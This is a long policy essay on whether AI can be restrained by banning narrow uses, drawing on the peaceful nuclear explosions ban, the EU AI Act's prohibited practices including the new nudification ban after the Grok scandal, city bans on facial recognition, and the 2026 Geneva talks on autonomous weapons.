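In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals, open gas fields and create underground storage. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". But the treaty also forbade those countries to acquire a nuclear explosive device for any purpose, so a nuclear power would have had to supply the device and keep control of it. The drafters evidently already doubted that anyone could distinguish a nuclear explosive meant for digging from a weapon.

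India, which had not signed the treaty, called its 1974 test peaceful, but this reassured few other governments. By 1996, the final year of negotiations on a complete test ban, the Americans and Russians had both abandoned their programmes of peaceful nuclear explosions, which had polluted the environment and brought little or no economic benefit.

China wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, arguing that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers should carry out such explosions, under strict international monitoring. India then suggested including any country that had already conducted a peaceful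 explosion, which would have added India. Pakistan opposed any exception.

In February 1996, Iran offered a compromise that would let members approve an explosion in exceptional circumstances if four fifths of them agreed and inspectors verified that it was purely peaceful. Several governments liked this because they expected nobody would ever meet the conditions. Critics pointed out that a peaceful device is "essentially indistinguishable" from a bomb, as UNIDIR puts it, so anyone trying to prove that an explosion had no military benefit would need a team of weapon designers. The exception would have given weapons laboratories a respectable reason to continue their research.

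By the end of March most delegations had turned against allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. Article I of the treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China received a face-saving clause, drafted with Canada's help, under which a review conference may consider peaceful explosions if a member asks. To permit them, every member would have to agree at that conference and again at another one called to amend the treaty. The treaty has still not come into force, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

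The negotiators banned both peaceful and military nuclear explosions because they saw no way to separate them. They were able to do this because hardly anyone wanted the peaceful ones. If engineers had been using them to dig useful canals for twenty years, China would probably have had more allies in opposing the ban.

### Telling one purpose from another

These cases suggest that when a treaty bans one purpose of a technology and allows the rest, states can rely on the ban only if they can distinguish the banned purpose from the others. States can still agree to a ban without being able to do this. The Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons even though states had no reliable way to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, and they could not trust the ban.

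It also matters when a prohibited purpose becomes visible. An inspector can recognise a sarin plant before anyone is hurt, but the purpose of a chlorine cylinder may be clear only after it has fallen from an aircraft. Preventing attacks requires recognising the purpose early, whereas stigma can attach even if it becomes clear late, as with the airliners that governments might have turned into bombers.

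Political scientists who compared 24 kinds of arms technology found a second condition. They looked at how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions of a technology, and how widely armies and industries use it. Where the two versions look alike, governments need inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments refuse to let them in.

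Rockets illustrate the first of these conditions. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the same boosters and launch pads were used to launch both satellites and warheads. The Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Each side could tell the two kinds of rocket apart from a distance, and the governments agreed on limits without inspections.

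The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed in 1978 and 1979 to ban weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By then satellites served so many military and commercial tasks that American officials would not risk letting Soviet inspectors examine them. Two later rounds of talks also failed.

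Nuclear power lies between these cases. A plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also enrich uranium for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is for. But nuclear plants are few and are separate from other industries, and governments could admit inspectors without revealing much else.

The same researchers expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control in this way. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and inspectors who read the code would learn about much more than weapons. The researchers suggest that states should limit behaviour rather than capabilities, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. This amounts to treating AI as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine, and it is the best support so far for the argument's conclusion.

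### Defining an AI weapon

Some people think states could define AI weapons much as they defined biological ones. The obvious example is systems designed to find and destroy targets by themselves, which they consider no harder to distinguish from civilian software than an anthrax bomb is from a vaccine. Others reply that "AI weapon" has no clear meaning, so a complete ban like the one on biological weapons is implausible.

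If Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covered AI, it would forbid AI systems "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The limit on quantities would restrict almost nothing, because a single copy of a program would arouse no more suspicion than a single vial of bacteria, and anyone can make more copies at almost no cost. The limit on types would be more useful. Software trained only to recognise tanks and steer a missile into them has no evident peaceful use, and a treaty could name it. States negotiating over autonomous weapons are trying to draw roughly this kind of line.

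General models are much harder to classify. A bank or a thief can use the same model to look for security holes in the bank's computers, and a one-sentence instruction is enough to change the model's purpose. Retraining can also change the purpose of many specialised models, but it takes some data and skill.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because chlorine can also be put to a new purpose without itself changing, and the drafters wrote the general purpose criterion for such things. But the misuse of chlorine is easier to detect. Somebody has to buy it, ship it, load it onto an aircraft and drop it, and each step may leave invoices, witnesses or a broken cylinder. An instruction to a model leaves a line in a log, if the company that runs the model keeps one. If the user has downloaded the model, nobody else has to see the instruction.

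Companies that run models on their own computers are somewhat like the Indian chlorine exporter. They can ask what a customer wants the model for. They can also look for signs of misuse, which an exporter can't easily do once the goods have left. But a customer can lie to them, as the Sudanese importer is alleged to have lied about drinking water.

The comparison between AI and cryptography is less encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likened the two because both run on ordinary computers, consist of algorithms and have a very wide range of legitimate uses. It suggested that governments might by default end up controlling AI in similar ways. The American government used to restrict exports of strong encryption as though it were a weapon, but it dropped most of those restrictions around 2000, when the software had spread abroad and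 online shops needed it.

Purposes with visible effects are better candidates for a ban. An observer may not be able to tell what a model is for, but a fake recording of a candidate's voice or a ransomware attack on a hospital can sometimes be traced to the person responsible. The EU's bans on particular AI practices rest largely on this idea. They would have much less effect on a purpose that stays hidden until it succeeds, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

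States sometimes ban an activity even when they cannot tell its purposes apart, however, as they did with nuclear explosions in 1996. Someone convinced that no one can separate the dangerous purposes of a very capable model from the harmless ones could cite the test ban as a reason to prohibit the model altogether, instead of restricting only narrow uses. Unless the ban covered only models that nobody had yet built, states would have to give up far more than China did, because China gave up explosions that nobody was carrying out.

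## Restrictions on civilian uses

The best-known attempt to ban AI by purpose is Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Most face few rules or none, and those classed as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, will have to meet strict conditions. Article 5 bans a few more outright, and the Act calls these prohibited practices. Eight of them have been illegal since 2 February 2025:

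1. manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or probably will cause, significant harm
2. exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with the same result
3. social scoring, meaning that people suffer unfair treatment because a system has rated their behaviour or character
4. predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
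5. building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras
6. inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
7. using faces or other bodily data to deduce someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality
8. identifying people live in public places by such data for policing, with exceptions

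Most of these bans depend on a setting or a consequence as well as a purpose. An employer may not use cameras to guess whether staff are bored, but a shop may use them to guess whether customers are, if it tells them and meets the conditions for high-risk systems. The ban on copying faces is different because it forbids building the database regardless of how it is later used.

Disgrace was only one reason for banning a use of AI under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and a disgraceful use can be left out. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group on AI ethics, said in 2019 that he had helped draft "red lines" for the group, which replaced the phrase with "critical concerns" after industry representatives objected. The European Commission proposed four bans in 2021, and the European Parliament pressed for more. When the Commission reviewed the bans in its *Report adopted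 pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it looked for practices that violate EU values and that other EU laws do not adequately cover. One government had suggested banning AI meant to create malware that could harm critical infrastructure, but the Commission declined for the time being because other laws seemed to cover it.

### Social scoring and live identification

Social scoring had a bad reputation in Europe before anyone proposed banning it. From the mid-2010s, newspapers reported that China gave every citizen a single score, which it has never done, and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* imagined a similar system. China's social credit system is mostly a patchwork of company records and blacklists, though one blacklist did stop people who ignored court judgments from buying plane and train tickets. European politicians lost nothing by condemning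 social scoring, since no European company sold a product under that name.

The EU's ban on social scoring is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies when a system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the rating leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what they did, or in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of an insurer that prices life insurance using bank data about spending that has no bearing on the policy. An ordinary credit score based on relevant financial records remains lawful. People can reasonably disagree about what is "unrelated" or "out of proportion".

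The name "social scoring" also seems easier to condemn than the practice. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The scandal disgraced officials because it had ruined families, but few people called what had happened social scoring.

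In live identification, a computer compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. Police in the EU may do this in public places for only three reasons: to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in crimes that the Act lists, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, which can be stricter.

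The ban does not stop police from identifying a face in recorded footage, which they can do under the looser rules for high-risk systems. Companies may still make and sell the equipment, because this ban, unlike the other seven, covers only use. The whole Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore scan a railway station every day without breaking Article 5, but the ban would apply if the police borrowed the same cameras to look for burglars.

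These gaps only partly fit Premise 3, that nobody condemns what civilians and armies depend on. Governments did keep the uses they expected to need. But the EU's data protection authorities called in 2021 for a general ban on recognising people by their faces in public, and in 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification with no exceptions. Many people condemned the practice, but the governments that wanted it prevailed in the negotiations.

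### Enforcement so far

No regulator could enforce the bans during their first eighteen months. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to do so on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Many countries were not ready. Each had to name a contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. In its May review the Commission acknowledged "a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions", so it is too early to say whether regulators can enforce them effectively.

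In March 2025, weeks after the ban on live identification took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke Article 5, because attending a march is not one of the serious crimes it lists. Hungary could have argued that police would compare recorded pictures later instead of identifying marchers live. In June more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them, apparently more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

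The ban on scraping facial images largely repeats older law. The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. Under the older law, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it, so the authorities have struggled to collect, and the stricter ban does not solve that problem.

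### The Grok scandal

Software that removes clothes from photographs is older than the current generation of AI models. In June 2019 a programmer withdrew an app called DeepNude within days of the first press report, saying that the world was not ready for it. Others offered similar apps that few people had heard of. In late December 2025 users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly.

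The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 figure as a minimum, though it is an extrapolation. She argues that the failure was not an accident. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

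Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

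The scandal also changed the AI Act. When the Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to add to the bans in Article 5. The amendments it proposed that November, the Digital Omnibus on AI, were meant to simplify the Act and contained no new ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Four months later, both Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, had added one. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes the ban to the scandal and a group of 57 members of the European Parliament.

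The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Legislators were relaxing the Act in general while tightening it for this use, which suggests that revulsion at the use motivated them more than an appetite for regulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament responsible for the amendments, told colleagues that people used such systems on women and children "to humiliate them, degrade them, and objectify them". His words express a stigma that drew on a much older one. The public already thought it shameful to undress a stranger or abuse a child, and only had to be persuaded that the makers of the software shared the blame.

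Not everyone thought a new ban was the right response. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but complains that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure. It also objects that companies may still export systems that are illegal in the EU. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just vigorous enforcement of existing ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the best answer to her doubt, which is that laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly address the spread of these images on platforms, after they have been made.

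### How a general system can fall under the ban

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It consists of two new points in Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover invented people or cartoonish bodies. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The main exceptions are for people with a legal right to make this material, such as police investigators or testers checking whether a system will produce it.

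A company can break the ban by offering a system intended for the purpose, such as a "nudify" app, or one that was never meant for it but is too easy to use that way. In the second case, regulators would have to establish both that the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct misuse.

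The maker of a general image generator that can edit any photograph may have had advertising agencies in mind, but anyone could foresee that some users would upload a picture of a classmate to make a nude image. If ordinary requests repeatedly produced nude pictures, the system would satisfy the first condition, and its legality would depend on its safeguards. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, these could include removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and monitoring for abuse. Without adequate safeguards, the whole generator would be as illegal as the nudify app, regardless of its legitimate uses.

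Businesses that use such systems break the ban only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material. The Act does not cover purely private use of AI, so a teenager who uses it at home to make a nude image of a classmate would usually fall under national criminal law instead.

Here a ban on a use begins to regulate a technology. Under the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a stock of chlorine is illegal only if its holder intends to poison people, whereas the AI Act makes a system illegal if its maker failed to guard against what others might intend to do with it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the ban, said that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so legislators were "going against the technology itself" (Euronews, 2026). He overstated this a little, because the recitals allow companies to develop the capability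 as long as they control what reaches the market. In practice the ban works like the electrical code of 1897, which let everyone use dangerous currents but specified how to insulate the wires.

The line between lawful and banned systems is also not very clear. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, but under the recitals, measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood are also acceptable if they match the state of the art. A system that was lawful one year could become illegal the next because competitors had developed better filters. The rule is even harder to apply to systems that people can download and alter, since a court would have to decide how much alteration counts as significant. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

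This only partly supports the conclusion that lasting restraint must target narrow uses. The stigma attaches to something narrow, but the duty it produced applies to every widely available image generator. A stigma can restrain how companies build a technology without covering all of it, but it seems to need a harm that engineers can filter out while leaving the rest of the system useful.

Whether this ban will hold depends largely on obscure firms outside the EU. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the limit is whichever is lower, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. The Commission therefore began with the companies through which people find such apps. On the first day, it asked Google, Apple and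 Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography, but found live manipulated images of only eight. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. These pages do not generate images themselves, and Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them explicitly. Britain has acted more directly by making it a crime to make or supply these tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on the new offences.

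### The case against facial recognition itself

Some critics want to go further and treat a whole technique as shameful. The media scholar Luke Stark called facial recognition "the plutonium of AI" in a 2019 essay of that name. He argues that these systems turn faces into numbers and sort them, that sorting people by their faces invites sorting them by race, and that societies have always used such sorting to rank people. In his view, the technique is therefore harmful whatever its makers intend. He thinks facial recognition, like plutonium, has a few legitimate uses under very strict control, and he would ban it for almost every practical purpose.

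The argument fits some facial recognition systems better than others. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored pattern and does not sort people into categories, whereas a police search compares one face with millions. Facial recognition is also harder to control than plutonium, which weakens the comparison between them. Governments can guard plutonium because making it requires a reactor, but anyone can download facial recognition software for free.

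The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) they argued that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, that cameras are already everywhere, and that governments already hold named photographs, as in driving licence records. A state could therefore start tracking everyone quickly, cheaply and in secret. Hartzog and Selinger did not trust ordinary regulation to prevent this. They thought that requiring police to get a warrant, for example, would let the technology spread until people considered it normal and few resisted.

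The proposal is to stigmatize a technology before anyone depends on it, as states did with blinding lasers. This would rule out useful work that careful rules might have allowed, such as finding a kidnapped child. The disagreement is therefore about whether such rules would stay in place once police have the equipment, a prediction that American cities have tested.

### City bans and their reversal

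In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban did not apply to businesses, residents or the federal agencies at the airport. But it did cover phones that could unlock by recognising a face, which many city employees carried, so the board amended the ordinance that December to let employees keep them. Other cities, including Oakland, Berkeley, Boston and Minneapolis, passed their own bans, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops and other private businesses open to the public.

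For a while companies treated facial recognition as disreputable. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. No law required these decisions. Like the supermarkets that dropped genetically modified food, each company seems to have feared being the last one still selling the product.

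Much of the criticism was about accuracy. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time, but about lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time. Identifying a person is a different task, but false matches soon led police to arrest the wrong people too. In January 2020 Detroit police held Robert Williams, a Black man, for about thirty hours after a false match. Basing a stigma on errors is risky because engineers can reduce them, as Rosert and Sauer warned in the case of autonomous weapons.

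Some governments began to loosen their restrictions when violent crime rose. Virginia, which in 2021 had barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, let them use it again from July 2022. The same month New Orleans, which had banned it in December 2020, allowed police to use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts from a privately run network of cameras, although the city's rules did not provide for such alerts. The police chief had suspended them that April. In 2024 the newspaper had found that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

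This is roughly what Hartzog and Selinger predicted about limited rules, but outright bans fared little better in Virginia and New Orleans. Bans remain in force in San Francisco, Boston and Portland. They hold best where the police have never used the technology much, as the weak form of Premise 3 would also predict.

Elsewhere police use has grown. Since 2025, American immigration agents have been scanning faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. In January 2026 the British government said it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from ten to fifty. London's Metropolitan Police reported that it made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after scanning more than three million faces, with ten false alerts.

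Stark's position counts against Premise 2, that a general-purpose technology has nothing for stigma to attach to, because he condemns facial recognition, a specific technique within AI, for almost every purpose. But his view never became common. The cities banned government use, and most people who supported those bans kept using their faces to unlock their phones.

### Taboos and ordinary rules

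Of these bans, only the one on child sexual abuse material rests on a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, meaning something that people do not do or even discuss as an option. That taboo is far older than AI. No company asked for permission to make such material, and legislators made exceptions only for people such as investigators and testers, who handle it in order to stop it.

Nudify apps are strongly stigmatised but not taboo. Hardly anyone defends them in public, and the Green group in the European Parliament could build its campaign, Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, on the charge that technology companies profit from sexual abuse. But the campaign also reports sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women, so evidently plenty of people make these pictures when they can do so anonymously. The stigma got a law passed very quickly, but it has much less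 effect on anonymous users and firms with no reputation to protect.

The stigma on social scoring is mainly on the label. A government would be ashamed to announce a social scoring system, but an insurer or a welfare office can do something close to it under another name and may not think it is breaking a rule. Similarly, copying faces from the internet has made Clearview notorious in Europe, but American police forces still pay to search the database it built.

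The remaining bans look like ordinary regulation. The first two depend on proof of significant harm, as many consumer laws do. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools, and the European Commission saw no immediate need to extend it to migration control because it lacked evidence that the existing rules for high-risk systems were insufficient. The ban on live identification works much like a licensing system, with a list of permitted purposes and a judge who approves each use. Police in London put up signs telling passers-by that the cameras are running, which suggests they are not ashamed of using them.

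## Restrictions on military uses

The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, so limits on military AI depend on what governments will accept for themselves. Campaigners have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Stop Killer Robots coalition has worked since 2013 to make these weapons as unacceptable as landmines. If lasting restraint on AI has to target narrow uses, autonomous weapons look like a promising choice.

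### Why autonomous weapons are hard to condemn

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. Their main reason is that autonomy is a function added to weapons, not a kind of weapon, and it can vary from one minute to the next. A drone may have a pilot until jamming cuts the radio link and software takes over, and it may look the same as a drone that software never controls. Critics therefore have to show that an army used an autonomous weapon before they can shame it for doing so.

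Autonomous weapons also lack a distinctive injury or image, such as the amputees and the blindness that earlier campaigners could point to. The phrase "killer robots" served instead, and newspapers illustrated it with the Terminator, but it made the weapons sound like science fiction and let governments dismiss the talks as premature. Yet a few such weapons already existed. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Since 2022 the war in Ukraine has supplied many images, including videos of drones chasing individual soldiers. These have helped the campaign less than one might expect, because human pilots flew most of those drones and viewers can't tell them from autonomous ones.

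Campaigners therefore relied heavily on the argument that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, which had worked against mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, agreed that software could not do this, because whether somebody is a civilian depends on context that a machine does not understand. But they thought the argument might no longer hold as software improved. They also disliked its implication that an army may let machines kill people as long as the victims are soldiers. And it encourages governments to settle for mild limits, such as using the weapons only on the high seas, where there are few civilians.

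### Human dignity and the duty of control

As a remedy, Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, because it reduces a human being to a data point. Soldiers have dignity too, so this objection would hold however much the software improved. Rosert and Sauer also want campaigners to ask for a duty instead of a ban, in the form of a requirement in the laws of war that humans keep meaningful control over the use of force. Nobody would then need to sort weapons into autonomous and ordinary ones, only to determine whether a person had made the decision.

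One objection is that it makes no difference to the dead whether a human or a machine killed them. Rosert and Sauer reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose soldiers no longer carry the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. The first reply is weaker than the second, because an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a decision, and a gunner who fires a shell at a map reference knows nothing about the people under it. The officer and the gunner differ in how much they know about whom the weapon will hit, and this difference of degree supports a duty of control but not a bright line.

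Other critics say that dignity is too vague a concept. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already depend on vague concepts, such as "unnecessary suffering". This answer works better for lawyers than for campaigners, who got blinding lasers banned by talking about blindness, a concrete harm. Rosert and Sauer concede that dignity is not central to the Geneva talks, which concern the laws of war, but they think it resonates in other parts of the UN and with the public. They cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons.

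Rosert and Sauer say little about what should happen if autonomous weapons turned out to be better than people at sparing civilians. Someone who puts dignity first would then have to accept some additional civilian deaths, and it is not obvious how many. Rosert and Sauer think such progress is unlikely, which makes the question less urgent but does not answer it.

A duty of control is also hard to enforce through shame. Gas causes distinctive injuries, but the damage from a strike doesn't show whether the army observed a duty of control. And control can be nominal. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had often spent about twenty seconds approving each target suggested by a system called Lavender in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the officers were right, a person approved every strike, so the system was not an autonomous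 weapon, but few people would call that meaningful control.

### The Red Cross's categories

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed that states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and could operate only where there are no civilians, for a limited time and in a limited area. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. In August the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC 2026).

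The ban on weapons that target people has the best chance of creating a stigma. It covers a narrower category than "autonomous weapons" and describes something most people can picture, a machine that hunts human beings. Campaigners could also link it to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them without anyone having chosen that person as a target. The Harpy would remain lawful under the conditions.

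The boundary is still imperfect. A weapon that looks for tanks will kill their crews, so the rule has to depend on what the weapon searches for, not who dies. A software update might also teach a drone that recognises vehicles to recognise people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, would prohibit weapons that target people by design or in practice, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. That wording would cover the drone, but perhaps only after somebody has used it.

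Appeals to restrict autonomous weapons already use the language of taboo. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for urgent rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026).

### The text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block any decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group finished on 4 September 2026.

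The group's report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that members understood the definition to depend on what a system can do. Some delegations had wanted it to depend on a system's purpose or main function, but the group did not adopt their proposals.

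The group thus took the opposite approach to the drafters of the laser protocol, who banned only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The advantage is that a manufacturer cannot escape the definition by saying that it built the weapon for something else. But a definition this broad covers many weapons that hardly anyone wants to condemn, probably including some naval guns that shoot down missiles automatically. It identifies the weapons states might regulate, and campaigners would still have to say which of them are disgraceful.

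In den Bosch also explained when human choice takes a weapon outside the definition. A missile is not autonomous in this sense if soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send the missile to destroy it, but it is autonomous if they set it to look for a class of target, such as any tank, and it selects which objects to attack.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari thinks the definition may reach further than its drafters meant. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final text covers components "operating together". A modern army may link many sensors and computers, any of which could pass a target to any weapon. Sari worries that equipment that is not itself a weapon could count as part of one merely because it might contribute to an attack, and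 that states might then have to review its legality. The difficulty Rosert and Sauer saw in calling autonomy a category therefore remains, even with an agreed definition.

The report also requires "control and human judgment" over these weapons. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant human control at every stage. Russia also welcomed the report and believes each state should choose its own methods of control.

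Supporters of a treaty were less happy. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The most important omission concerns weapons that target people. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) complained that states had not addressed them. On 3 December, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the Red Cross's law blog, urged states to return to the idea of a specific ban on such weapons.

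### What governments wanted and what they agreed

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions governments took at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It maintained that existing law covers these weapons and that they could reduce the harm of war. The United States called the text a collective success but wanted more time, "almost certainly" several years, to work out how existing law applies. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply that law. India asked for rules that would not impede research and peaceful uses, and added that "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided".

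India's request suggests that at least one government fears a stigma on a weapon would spread to the technology inside it. Nuclear power gives some reason for this fear, but the ban on blinding lasers did not stigmatize other lasers.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted negotiations to begin at the review conference in November. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that a protocol should "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if governments only meant to keep talking. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text grew from 42 in September 2025 to over 70. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding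 treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign counts 130 supporters worldwide and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

The conference ran over time and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Its president, Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The 128 members will elaborate an instrument by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Diplomats are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer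 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

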